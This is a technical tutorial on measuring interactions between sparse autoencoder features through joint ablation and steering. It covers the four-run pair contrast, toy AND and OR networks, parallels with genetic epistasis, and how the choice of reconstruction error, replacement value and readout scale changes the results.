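# Measuring interactions between sparse autoencoder features by joint ablation and steering

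## What it means for two features to interact

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break down the internal activity of a larger one, such as a language model or a model of cells or DNA. At each layer, the larger network holds a list of numbers, called the activation vector, for every word or gene in its input. The individual numbers rarely mean anything a person could name. The SAE rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, drawn from a dictionary of thousands. Many features have a recognisable meaning. For example, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a feature for Google's language model Gemma-2-2B that is active on most words beginning with S.

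Two features interact when changing both has an effect on the model's output that differs from the sum of their separate effects. To learn what a feature does, researchers remove or amplify it and record how the output changes, which gives one effect per feature. But explanations of a model's behaviour usually involve several features, as do many attempts to control it, and the separate effects may not add up to the combined effect.

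### Features, contributions and interventions

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the activation vector h into a list of feature activations z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of h, written ĥ:

z = σ(Eh + e)

ĥ = Dz + b = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

E and D are matrices of learned weights, and e and b are learned constants. The function σ sets low values to zero, so only a few features are active on any one input. The activation zᵢ measures how strongly feature i is present, and dᵢ, a column of D, is the feature's decoder direction. The feature's contribution is the vector it adds to the sum, zᵢdᵢ. The sum does not match h exactly, and the difference h − ĥ is the reconstruction error.

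Ablating a feature means subtracting its contribution from h, or replacing that contribution with a reference value, during a forward pass (one run of the model from input to output). The rest of h stays the same, and the later layers compute from the altered vector. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, leave the reconstruction error in place, as do Chanin and colleagues. With no feature ablated, the output is then exactly that of the original model, so an imperfect SAE does not disturb the comparison.

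Steering means adding a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to h. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) steered Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells, by adding (α − 1)zᵢdᵢ with α set to 2 or 5, which multiplies the feature's contribution by α. Setting α to 0 ablates the feature.

The readout is the single number the experimenter takes from the model's output. Chanin and colleagues prompted the model for the first letter of a word. Their readout was the logit of the correct letter (the model's raw score for it, before conversion into a probability) minus the average logit of the other 25 letters.

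### Four runs and one number

Take two features, A and B, that are both active on some input. Let u be the contribution of A, v the contribution of B, and r everything else in the activation vector, including the other features and the reconstruction error. The measurement takes four forward passes, which differ only in the vector passed on to the later layers:

- r + u + v, with both features kept, gives the readout y(AB);
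- r + u, with only A kept, gives y(A);
- r + v, with only B kept, gives y(B);
- r, with neither kept, gives y(none).

The pair contrast is

I = y(AB) − y(A) − y(B) + y(none).

This is the effect of removing both features minus the effects of removing each one. Removing both changes the readout by y(none) − y(AB). Removing A leaves B, so the change is y(B) − y(AB), and removing B changes the readout by y(A) − y(AB). Subtracting the single changes from the joint change gives

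[y(none) − y(AB)] − [y(B) − y(AB)] − [y(A) − y(AB)] = I.

Each bracket is the readout after removal minus the readout before, so a drop counts as negative. Usually the features support the readout, and removing them lowers it. A positive I then means that removing both features lowers the readout by less than the sum of the two single removals (subadditive removal), and a negative I means that it lowers the readout by more (superadditive removal). If removing the features raises the readout, a positive I means superadditive removal and a negative I means subadditive removal.

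### Why a linear decoder does not make effects additive

The decoder only adds feature contributions, so removing A and B together changes the activation vector by exactly the sum of the changes from removing each alone. This holds at the layer where the SAE is applied, but the readout comes many layers later.

Ma and colleagues prove that additivity would carry through if the rest of the network were affine over the tested states, that is, if the readout were a fixed weighted sum of the entries of the vector plus a constant. Write this as y = c + w·h, where w holds the weights. The four readouts are then

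y(AB) = c + w·r + w·u + w·v

y(A) = c + w·r + w·u

y(B) = c + w·r + w·v

y(none) = c + w·r

and in the pair contrast every term cancels, so I = 0. The result holds for any two features and any directions u and v. A contrast other than zero is therefore evidence that the rest of the network is not affine across these four states.

Real networks depart from the affine case in at least three places. One is the activation function, which usually has a bend or threshold. The common ReLU function, for example, returns positive inputs unchanged and returns zero otherwise.

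Normalisation can also make features interact, because it rescales the activation vector by its overall size, so a large contribution from one feature shrinks all the others. Suppose r, u and v each have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the readout is the component along u after division by the vector's length. With both features kept, the readout is 1/√3, or about 0.58. With only A kept, it is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and with only B or neither feature kept, it is zero. The contrast is about −0.13, even though B has no component along u.

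Attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the input, multiplies quantities that both depend on activation vectors. If A sets the weight that a later position gives to this one, and B supplies the content multiplied by that weight, the readout contains the product of the two. When both factors are 1, the product is 1, and removing either factor makes it 0, so I = +1.

How much these nonlinear parts disturb additivity in practice has to be measured. Ma and colleagues found some departure from additivity in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour they tested, though in many the departure was small.

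### An AND and an OR

Two toy networks show what the sign of the contrast means. The variable a is 1 when feature A is kept and 0 when it is removed, and b is defined the same way for feature B. The third row of the table is a plain sum, for comparison.

| Rest of the network | y(AB) | y(A) | y(B) | y(none) | Cost of each single removal | Cost of joint removal | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
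| ReLU(a + b − 1), an AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| min(1, a + b), an OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| a + b | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the AND case, the output is 1 only when both features are present. Removing either one lowers the output to 0, and removing the other as well has no further effect. The two separate drops sum to 2 but the joint drop is 1, so removal is subadditive. In the OR case, either feature is enough to produce the output. Removing one therefore changes nothing, while removing both lowers the output by 1, so removal is superadditive.

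Backup between features therefore shows up as superadditive removal, and joint dependence as subadditive removal. The labels swap if the experimenter starts with neither feature and adds them. In the AND, adding A or B alone gains nothing and adding both gains 1, so joint dependence is superadditive when features are added. Many readers will expect the same label for removal, because "both are needed" sounds like two things achieving more together than apart. The pair contrast for the AND is +1 whether features are removed or added, since it also equals the gain from adding both features minus the two single gains.

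Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, make the same point about larger components of a model. Disabling components one at a time finds both inputs of an AND but neither input of an OR, and restoring them one at a time in a disabled model does the reverse. A researcher who ablates features one at a time can therefore miss both features in an OR pair.

Backup in real models is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) that take over when another head is disabled, and cite a finding that the substitute restores about 0.7 of the lost effect. Suppose the original head adds X to the readout, and the substitute adds nothing while the original is working. Removing the original then lowers the readout by 0.3X, removing the substitute changes nothing, and removing both lowers it by X. The contrast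 is −0.7X. This is a weaker form of the OR pattern, in which ablating the original head alone still shows part of its effect.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, classify the connections between components of language models by the same three patterns, which they call AND, OR and ADDER gates. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined several backup paths for one function, and AND gates often joined paths for different functions that the task needed. This fits the interpretation of the toy cases, although Chen and colleagues studied connections between components, not SAE features.

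However, the contrast does not identify a mechanism. ReLU(a + b − 1) can also describe a readout that has hit its floor. If removing one feature takes the score to zero, removing the other cannot lower it further, whatever the two features do inside the model. The two toy networks also share the same bend, at a + b = 1, because min(1, a + b) equals a + b − ReLU(a + b − 1). The bend makes the contrast nonzero only when the four runs fall on both sides of it. The contrast is zero for ReLU(a + b), and also for ReLU(a + b − 2), whose output is zero in all four runs. In a real network, the constant inside the function includes the contributions of other features, so a pair's contrast can change with the features around it.

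### Where the method comes from

Statisticians call the four runs a two-by-two factorial experiment, in which each of two treatments is either present or absent. The interaction is the effect of one treatment when the other is present minus its effect when the other is absent. Rearranging the pair contrast gives this difference: [y(AB) − y(B)] − [y(A) − y(none)].

Geneticists study the same kind of interaction between mutations and call it epistasis. William Bateson coined the term in 1909, originally for one gene variant masking the effect of another (Zhang, 2017, *Epistasis Analysis Goes Genome-Wide*). According to *Genetic interaction networks* (Boucher and Jenna, 2013), the term gained its statistical meaning nine years later, when it came to describe a double mutant that deviates from what would be expected from the two single mutants. *The Context-Dependence of Mutations* (Poelwijk,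 Krishna and Ranganathan, 2016) defines epistasis between two mutations as (y₁₁ − y₁₀) − (y₀₁ − y₀₀), where 1 marks a mutated site and 0 an unmutated one. Replacing mutation with ablation gives the pair contrast. Swapping 0 and 1 at both sites doesn't change the value, so 1 can mark either ablated features or kept ones.

The closest counterpart of joint ablation is the double knockout, in which geneticists delete two genes from the same organism. Zhang describes a map of interactions between nearly all pairs of about 6,000 yeast genes, estimated from the growth rates of single and double deletion mutants. The best-known pattern is synthetic lethality, where the organism survives either deletion but not both. If normal growth is 1 and each single mutant grows normally, the four readouts are 1, 1, 1 and 0, the same as in the OR. Zhang's simple explanation is that the two genes have similar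 functions, so one can stand in for the other, which is also the explanation for the OR.

Geneticists also found that calling a combined effect "different from expected" requires a rule for how independent effects combine, and addition is only one option. Poelwijk and colleagues insist that this rule be stated and justified first. For the binding of two proteins, the rule comes from physics, because the effects of independent mutations add in the free energy of binding. Growth rates have no such obvious rule, and yeast geneticists often multiply instead. Suppose two mutants each grow at half the normal rate and the double mutant at a quarter. Under multiplication there is no interaction, because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Under addition there is one, because the contrast is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = +0.25. *A self-consistent probabilistic formulation for inference of interactions* plots both measures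 for the same yeast data and shows that they diverge. For a language model, the equivalent choice is between logits and probabilities, and two features that are additive in one need not be additive in the other.

Two genes can interact genetically without their products touching, and Boucher and Jenna point out that the genes need not even be active in the same cell. Similarly, a nonzero contrast means that the effects of features A and B on the readout depend on each other, but those effects may combine many layers after the features themselves.

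*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes an early application of pairwise removal to an artificial neural network. Meyes, Lu and colleagues trained a small classifier on images of handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of 20 and 10 units and an accuracy of 94.6% on 10,000 test images. They removed units of the first hidden layer singly and in pairs by setting all their incoming weights to zero. Removing a single unit lowered accuracy by between 1.4 and 44.5 percentage points, depending on the unit. Removing some pairs did more damage than the sum of their single removals. After losing one pair, the network misclassified more than half of the images of the digit 6, although it had classified those images correctly after losing either unit alone.

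The study also contains an example of the swapped sign. Removing unit 5 improved accuracy on the digit 5 by 3.14 points, removing unit 10 improved it by 0.45 points, and removing both improved it by 5.16 points. Removal was superadditive because the joint improvement exceeded the sum of the separate ones, but the contrast I is positive (5.16 − 3.14 − 0.45 = +1.57 points). Sorting pairs by the sign of I alone would therefore group this pair with the ANDs.

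### "Synergy" and "redundancy"

Papers use "redundancy" and "synergy" inconsistently, and the same superadditive result can go by either name. Meyes and colleagues say "redundancy" when removing two units together does more damage than the two single removals combined, because each unit had been compensating for the other. Kendiukhov says "synergy" when joint removal has a larger effect than the sum, and "redundancy" when it has a smaller one. Boucher and Jenna give "synergistic" as a standard name for a double mutant that is worse off than expected, but synthetic lethality, the extreme case, is usually explained by saying that the genes are redundant. A writer who uses these words has to say whether they describe features being removed or added, and on what scale zero interaction means additivity.

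The choice of word can affect the conclusion. Kendiukhov removed features of Geneformer in pairs and triplets, found almost no superadditive effects, and inferred that the model has no logical gates that need several features of a pathway at once. But in the toy cases, such gates make the effects of removal subadditive. When a gate needs two features, removing both has half the summed effect of removing each alone, and the fraction is a third when it needs three. Kendiukhov's ratio of joint to summed effects also fell from pairs to triplets. The near absence of superadditive effects is instead evidence against OR-type backup among the features tested. A simple chain could also explain the result, since the features in each triplet came from three successive depths of the network, and removing an early one would leave the later ones with little to pass on.

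## Choosing what to remove, what to put in its place and what to measure

To compute the pair contrast, the experimenter has to decide what counts as removing a feature and which number to take from the output. For the same two features on the same input, these decisions can change the size of the contrast and sometimes its sign.

### Keeping or discarding the reconstruction error

An experimenter can subtract a feature's contribution from the original activation vector h, which leaves the reconstruction error in place. The alternative is to run the model on the SAE's reconstruction ĥ and subtract the contribution from that, which discards the error. If ε is the error h − ĥ, and u and v are the contributions of features A and B, the later layers receive these vectors:

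| Run | Error kept | Error discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Both features kept | h | h − ε |
| Only A kept | h − v | h − ε − v |
| Only B kept | h − u | h − ε − u |
| Neither kept | h − u − v | h − ε − u − v |

Discarding the error term ε changes even the run that keeps both features, so the baseline for the whole comparison is no longer the original model.

If the rest of the network were affine, discarding ε would change all four readouts by the same amount and leave the contrast unchanged. In a real network, the contrast can change. Suppose the readout is ReLU(a + b + m − 2), with a and b as in the toy networks above and m equal to 1 when the error is kept and 0 when it is discarded. Keeping the error gives the AND network, whose contrast is +1. Discarding it makes all four readouts 0, so the contrast is also 0 and the experimenter would miss an interaction that exists in the original model.

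Ma and colleagues discuss a more drastic method, which rebuilds the vector from the selected features alone and so discards all the other features as well. They decided against it because the discarded part can affect behaviour. Keeping that part also gives tests of different SAEs the same baseline, the original activation, instead of a different reconstruction for each SAE.

Discarding the error makes sense when the claim is about the reconstruction, for example how well it can replace the original activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) discards the error in nine language models, from GPT-2 to Gemma-2-9B, so its results describe models that run on an SAE's output.

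Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, removes a feature while keeping the SAE's reconstruction error, without computing that error. The method is to encode the original vector, set the feature's activation to zero, decode the result, subtract the decoding of the unedited activations, and add the difference to the original vector. The decoder's constant b cancels in the subtraction, so the difference is −zᵢdᵢ. Some published SAEs also rescale their activations, so anyone who computes zᵢdᵢ directly has to include the scaling factor, as Guo, Li and Chen (2026) do in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*.

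### Zero, a mean or a value from another input

Replacing a feature's activation z with a reference value r adds (r − z)d to the activation vector, where d is the feature's decoder direction. Zero ablation sets r to 0, so the contrast compares the features with their absence. Mean ablation sets r to the feature's average activation over a set of reference inputs, so the contrast compares this input with a typical one. Resampled ablation takes r from another input, so the contrast compares the two inputs.

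The choice of replacement value can reverse the sign of an interaction. Suppose the readout is the product of two activations, 3 for A and 0.5 for B. If we replace activations with zero, the readout is 1.5 with both unchanged and zero otherwise, so the contrast is 1.5. If we replace them with their means, and both means are 1, the readout is 1.5 with both unchanged, 3 with only B replaced, 0.5 with only A replaced and 1 with both replaced, so the contrast is 1.5 − 3 − 0.5 + 1 = −1. For a product, the contrast is (z_A − r_A)(z_B − r_B), where z is the activation and r is the replacement value. It is negative when one activation is above its replacement value and the other is below.

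Most SAE features are inactive on most inputs, so zero is an ordinary value for them, but the mean may not be. For example, a feature with an activation of 10 on one input in twenty and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.5, a value it never takes. Mean ablation also adds the feature wherever it was absent. In effect, it is zero ablation followed by steering at every edited position, with strength r equal to the mean activation.

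Guo and colleagues studied both kinds of ablation in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as naming a country's capital or subtracting two-digit numbers. They took the means from a separate set of prompts for the same task and kept the reconstruction error. They tested whether a linear probe, a regression of the model's output on the feature's strength at the last position of the prompt, could predict the effect of an ablation. They compared the probe's prediction with an estimate from the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activations.

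In 213 of the 756 feature-task combinations tested with zero ablation, the feature had a non-negligible estimated effect although it was never active at the last position. Its effect came entirely from earlier positions, so the probe predicted no change. Mean ablation produced no such cases, because replacing 0 with the mean changes the last position too.

The probe's errors also changed with the replacement value. On Gemma-2-2B, its prediction had the wrong sign for 11% of combinations under zero ablation and 29% under mean ablation. On Llama-3.1-8B, the number rose from 3 to 8 out of 23, but on GPT-2 the share fell slightly, from 24% to 20%. These results are for single features, but a pair contrast also depends on the replacement value.

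When resampling a pair, the experimenter also has to choose whether to take the replacement values for A and B from the same input. Doing so ensures that the model has produced that combination at least once, while values from two different inputs may form a combination that never occurs. Either way, the contrast depends on the inputs drawn, so the experimenter has to average over many draws.

### How much to remove, and at which positions

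Removal can also be partial, and subtracting half of a contribution is the same as replacing z with z/2. Full removal shows what happens without the feature, whereas a partial one tests how the output responds to a smaller change, nearer the model's ordinary state. The effects of smaller removals tend to look more additive. Ma and colleagues found that halving the removals brought the effects closer to a plain sum in eight of the nine settings they tried.

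Joint removal moves the activation vector farther than most single removals do, which can take it beyond the range where simple predictions hold. Guo and colleagues give an example from Gemma-2-9B, using the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is". Removing either of two features alone changed the log probability of "Italian" by close to the amount that the gradients predicted. For two sets of ten features, the summed gradient predictions were increases of 0.18 and 0.32 standard deviations, but removing the sets lowered the log probability by 0.14 and 0.07. A gradient prediction can fail because of a single feature's nonlinear effect, even without interactions, so this comparison does not replace the four runs.

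The experimenter must also choose which positions to edit, because each token (a word or piece of a word) in the input has its own activation vector. Ma and colleagues edit one position and choose the 16 most active features there. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports ablations only at the last position of the prompt. The study removed sets of features that recur across tasks the model has to work out from examples in the prompt. Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type, by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. In one case, removing nine features lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others of similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average.

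Editing a single position isolates what the features do there, but it limits the test to features active together at that position. If A is inactive at the edited position, zero ablation of A changes nothing, so y(B) equals y(AB), y(none) equals y(A), and the contrast is zero by construction. The 213 cases that Guo and colleagues found show how easily this could happen at the last position, even with features that matter to the task.

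Attention can also carry information to the edited position from earlier ones, so removing a feature at one position may leave the same information available elsewhere. Guo and colleagues therefore edit every position except the first, where many language models have unusually large activations. With edits at many positions, A and B need not be active at the same token. A nonzero contrast may then come from attention combining information from a token where A is active with information from another token where B is active.

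### Two features in different layers

When A and B are in the same layer, removing A does not change B's contribution. When A is in an earlier layer, the layers in between compute from the altered vector, so B's activation usually changes before the experimenter intervenes on it. In Geneformer, Kendiukhov removed 120 features one at a time in 200 cells and found 52,116 links from a removed feature to a later feature that changed consistently. In 80% of these links, the later feature became weaker. In Kendiukhov's larger run, which covered all 4,065 sufficiently active features of one layer, removing a feature changed 343 features on average across three later layers.

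The experimenter therefore has to decide what removing B means once A has been removed. Suppose B's original activation is 3, and removing A lowers it to 1. Subtracting B's original contribution leaves −2, which an SAE with non-negative activations cannot produce. Subtracting B's current contribution leaves 0, but this requires running the model with A removed and encoding the vector at B's layer again.

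To see how this affects the contrast, suppose the later layers only add, so that the readout is the amount of B in the vector, plus 4 if A is kept or 0 if A is removed. The table also includes the option of removing A but restoring B to 3 whenever B counts as kept.

| Rule for feature B | y(AB) | y(A) | y(B) | y(none) | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the original contribution | 7 | 4 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
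| Subtract the current contribution | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 | +2 |
| Hold B at 3 when kept and 0 when removed | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the current contribution shows what the output would be with neither feature present. The contrast of +2 is correct for that question, because removing A already takes away 2 of B's 3 units, so removing B as well takes away only the remaining 1. But the contrast reflects A's effect on B, since the later layers only add the two features' effects.

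Subtracting the original contribution shows whether the effects of two fixed changes to the activation vectors add up. The subtracted vectors are the same in every run, so a simple chain like this one produces no contrast. The drawback is the value of −2, because a real network's response to such an unnatural vector may itself create a contrast. Steering doesn't require choosing a contribution, because its added vectors are fixed from the start. Ma and colleagues steered 16 features of Llama-3.1-8B in 16 different layers, with a fixed coefficient for each.

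Holding B at 3 isolates the effect A has without changing B. This is one way to separate direct from indirect effects. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) defines a component's direct effect as its own contribution to the output and its indirect effect as its influence through later layers, calculated by subtracting the direct effect from the total. In the example, removing A lowers the readout by 6, of which 4 is direct and 2 passes through B.

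### How the readout's scale changes the answer

Additivity also depends on the units of the readout. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the correct answer's logit is 4 higher than the other's. Removing A or B alone lowers this difference by 2, and removing both lowers it by 4. The probability of the correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the logit difference, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability.

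| Readout | Both kept | A or B removed | Both removed | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | −0.28 |
| Log probability | −0.02 | −0.13 | −0.69 | −0.46 |
| Loss | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.69 | +0.46 |

The effects of the two removals are exactly additive in logits. They are superadditive in probability, because removing either feature alone lowers the probability of the correct answer by 0.10 and removing both lowers it by 0.48, which looks like backup between the features. The contrast in loss has the opposite sign to the one in log probability, because damage raises the loss. Measured by accuracy, the model is still right when either feature is removed, and the two answers tie when both are.

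The result also depends on the baseline. If the logit difference starts at 0, the same two removals take the probability from 0.50 to 0.12 for each alone and to 0.02 for both. The contrast is now +0.28, and the pair looks like an AND. An experimenter who measured probabilities could report backup on prompts where the model is confident and joint dependence on prompts where it is undecided, even though the effects in logits are the same. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this distortion for a single component, where adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline.

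Log probability is similarly insensitive near certainty. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) points out that raising a probability from 99% to 99.9999% changes its log by only 0.01. The log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), rise by about 9.2 for the same change. For a choice between two answers, the logit difference equals the log-odds between them, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes.

These differences can change a study's conclusions. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested where GPT-2 XL recalls facts by corrupting the input and then restoring activations at different tokens of a fact's subject. With one type of corruption, restoring the last subject token had 4.33 times the effect of restoring the middle ones when measured by probability, and 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With another type, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so which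 tokens mattered more depended on the measure.

For pair contrasts, the logit difference is usually the best starting point. The model computes its logits as weighted sums of the final activation vector, so contributions that add in that vector also add in the logits. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes that this holds only if we ignore the normalisation of the final vector. Using logits also avoids the nonlinear step that turns them into probabilities, which would otherwise affect every pair contrast. Most of the readouts that Ma and colleagues used are logit differences. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a logit difference can change either because the correct answer loses support or because the wrong one gains it. Recording both logits distinguishes the two cases.

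*Answer, Assemble, Ace* still recommends probabilities for comparing models whose logits have different ranges, and for checking whether a change is specific to the answer or affects the whole vocabulary. Loss suits ordinary text, where there is no natural pair of answers to compare, but it is nonlinear in the same way as log probability. As a result, even the effects of removing two parts of one feature's contribution do not add exactly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* split each feature's contribution into two orthogonal parts and removed them separately and together. For 50 features of Pythia-1.4B, the separate effects on the loss summed to 2.91, against 2.68 for removing the whole contributions. For Llama-3.1-8B, they summed to 0.73, against 0.83.

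The readout can also be the activation of a feature in a later layer. This shows effects inside the model and gives thousands of readouts from the same runs. But these activations can't fall below zero, so a pair can look subadditive if removing A alone already brings the later feature to zero. Many SAEs also keep only the strongest features (32 in Kendiukhov's studies), so a later feature can drop to zero merely because others now rank above it. Reading the encoder's output before the cut-off avoids both problems.

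Standardising the effects also distorts the comparison. Kendiukhov's circuit tracing measures changes in later features by Cohen's d, the average change divided by its standard deviation across cells. Suppose removing A and removing B each change a later feature by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the changes are independent and add exactly in every cell. The joint change then has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, so its d is 1.41, which is 0.71 of the sum of the two separate d values. For three such features the ratio is 0.58.

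Kendiukhov's ratios of joint to summed effects are 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triplets. Exact additivity would give similar values on this scale, so the ratios are evidence of redundancy only if they were computed from raw changes.

### What to report

To make a contrast reproducible, a report has to state:

- the model, layer and SAE, including any scaling of its activations, and the numerical precision (in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, one joint ablation of 50 features overflowed in a 16-bit format and had to be rerun in another);
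- whether the reconstruction error stays in;
- the replacement value, and the inputs that supplied any mean or resampled value;
- the fraction removed and the positions edited, including whether these cover the first token and the tokens of the answer;
- for features in different layers, whether the later one loses its original or its current contribution, and whether it is held fixed when kept;
- the formula for the readout, with its units and the answers it compares;
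- all four readouts as well as the contrast, so that others can recompute it on another scale.

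## Testing a short list of pairs one at a time

With only a few pairs to test, an experimenter can compute each pair contrast directly from its definition, using four model runs per pair and input. The runs are simple, but keeping them comparable and reducing many contrasts to one score is harder. An unsuitable score can make additive effects look like redundancy.

### The four runs in practice

1. Choose the pair and the inputs before measuring any joint effect. With zero ablation, two features in the same layer can only produce a contrast on inputs where both are active at an edited position, so the experimenter can skip the rest.
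2. Run the unaltered model on each input. Store the readout, the activation vector at the SAE's layer and the contributions of A and B.
3. Subtract B's contribution from the stored vector, run the remaining layers and record the readout. Do the same for A, and then for both together, starting from the stored vector each time.
4. Compute the pair contrast I for each input.
5. Average the contrasts over the inputs, and report their spread and the four average readouts.
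6. Repeat all of this for control pairs.

Skipping inactive features reduced the number of removal runs by a factor of about 150 when Kendiukhov traced the effects of single features in Geneformer, the model of gene activity in cells. But skipping them also means that the average contrast describes only the inputs that remain. A contrast of 1 on 2% of inputs is an average of 0.02 over all inputs, so a report needs to give the share of inputs kept.

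Storing the unaltered run also saves time, because the layers before the SAE compute the same thing in all four runs. When Kendiukhov exhaustively traced one Geneformer layer, computing the unaltered runs once and reusing them cut the computing time from about 20 days to 17.7 hours. Pairs that share a feature can also share runs. For ten features, all 45 pairs take 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 runs per input, compared with 180 if each pair has its own four runs.

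Any random choice in the test must be the same in all four runs. Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, tested models that learn by filling in hidden parts of their input. They hid the same parts in every run, so that a change in the loss could only come from the removal. Rounding errors also matter, because the contrast is often small compared with the four numbers used to compute it. Repeating the unaltered run with a vector of zeros subtracted is a useful check, since the readout should not change.

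The mean of the per-input contrasts equals the contrast of the four mean readouts. The per-input values still matter, because the mean can be zero either when a pair is additive on every input or when its contrast is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half.

### What the control pairs are for

Control pairs show how large a contrast arises between features with no suspected relation. Their contributions must be similar in size to those of the tested pair. If the readout depends on the product of two contributions, doubling both makes the contrast four times as large, so a control pair of weak features would have a small contrast regardless of how the features are related.

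Tzanakakis and colleagues faced this problem with single removals. They compared unusually active rows of weights with five random rows from the same layer, but the random rows were only 3–8% as large on the measure they used. They therefore also compared the active rows with the five largest other rows in the layer. Removing even these did almost no harm, so size alone could not explain the effect of removing the active rows.

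Controls also show how much of a result depends on how the experimenter chose the features. Kendiukhov first traced Geneformer features with rich biological annotations. Between 50.9% and 68.5% of the links from a removed feature to a later one joined features that shared an annotation, depending on the model and the cells. For 20 randomly sampled features, the share was 21.5% to 26.3%. A list of pairs from well-understood pathways could have a similar bias, which testing random pairs of comparable strength would reveal.

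### Contrast or ratio

The contrast has the units of the readout, which makes it hard to compare across readouts or models. Many researchers therefore prefer a ratio, the joint effect divided by the sum of the single effects. Let D(A), D(B) and D(AB) be the drops in the readout after removing A, B and both. Then

I = D(A) + D(B) − D(AB)

R = D(AB) / (D(A) + D(B)) = 1 − I / (D(A) + D(B))

A ratio of 1 means the effects add. When the summed drop is positive, removal is subadditive if the ratio is below 1 and superadditive if it is above 1.

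The second formula divides the contrast by the sum of the single effects, so the ratio becomes unstable when that sum is close to zero. This happens when both effects are small, or when two large effects have opposite signs and nearly cancel. Some researchers avoid the second case by adding the effects' absolute values, which gives |D(AB)| / (|D(A)| + |D(B)|). The table compares the scores on four invented inputs for one pair.

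| Input | D(A) | D(B) | D(AB) | I | Signed ratio | Unsigned ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | +0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.3 | −0.25 | 6.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.0 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The mean contrast is +0.06, so removal is very slightly subadditive on average. The mean signed ratio of 2.19 suggests strong superadditivity, but nearly all of the excess over 1 comes from input 3, where the effects are tiny, and the median is 1. Dividing the average joint drop by the average summed drop gives 0.95, which also indicates slight subadditivity.

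The unsigned ratio fails on input 4, where the two effects add exactly but oppose each other. The resulting ratio of 0.05 looks like extreme redundancy. Opposed effects are common enough to matter. In Geneformer, about 80% of Kendiukhov's links were cases of weakening and the rest were cases of strengthening. Two removed features would therefore have opposite effects about 32% of the time if their signs were independent.

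The contrast, together with the four readouts, is therefore the safer main score. A ratio is a useful supplement if it is computed from averages over inputs and the sum of the single effects is well away from zero.

### Pairs and triplets in Geneformer

Kendiukhov's experiments removing features together in Geneformer show how much results can depend on the score. In the first experiment, the median ratio for 20 pairs of features from the same pathway was 0.74, and no pair was superadditive. The second experiment removed triplets of features, one each from layers 0, 5 and 11, and measured the effect on the activations of later SAE features.

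Three of the eight triplets concerned the transport of vesicles inside the cell, two concerned cell division, two concerned metabolism, and one combined DNA repair with cell division. For each triplet, Kendiukhov ran seven removals (each feature alone, each pair and all three) on 200 cells from a leukaemia cell line. The 11,200 runs took 6.5 hours. The ratio was about 0.59, and 7 of about 5,000 cases were superadditive. Kendiukhov concluded that the model is redundant and that its redundancy increases with each additional feature removed.

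Ratios below 1 cannot rule out gates that need several features at once, as the AND example showed. More fundamentally, the ratio may not measure additivity at all.

For triplets, Kendiukhov defines the ratio as

R(ABC) = |d(ABC)| / (|d(A)| + |d(B)| + |d(C)|)

where each d is a Cohen's d. The corresponding ratio for a pair is |d(AB)| / (|d(A)| + |d(B)|). If d has the same definition as in Kendiukhov's circuit tracing, exactly additive changes that vary independently across cells would give ratios of 0.71 for pairs and 0.58 for triplets, as calculated earlier.

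The changes need not be independent, however. If two equal and additive changes have correlation ρ across cells, the standard deviation of their sum is √(2 + 2ρ) times that of each one, so

R(AB) = 1/√(2 + 2ρ)

For triplets, the same reasoning gives R(ABC) = 1/√(3 + 6ρ). Kendiukhov's values of 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triplets would follow from exact additivity with correlations of about −0.09 and −0.02. The formula also predicts the fall from pairs to triplets, which Kendiukhov interprets as deepening redundancy.

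Unequal effects can move these values up or down. But if the additive changes are not negatively correlated, the ratio cannot exceed 1, because the standard deviation of their sum is at least as large as that of each change. Additive effects would therefore produce almost no superadditive cases on this scale.

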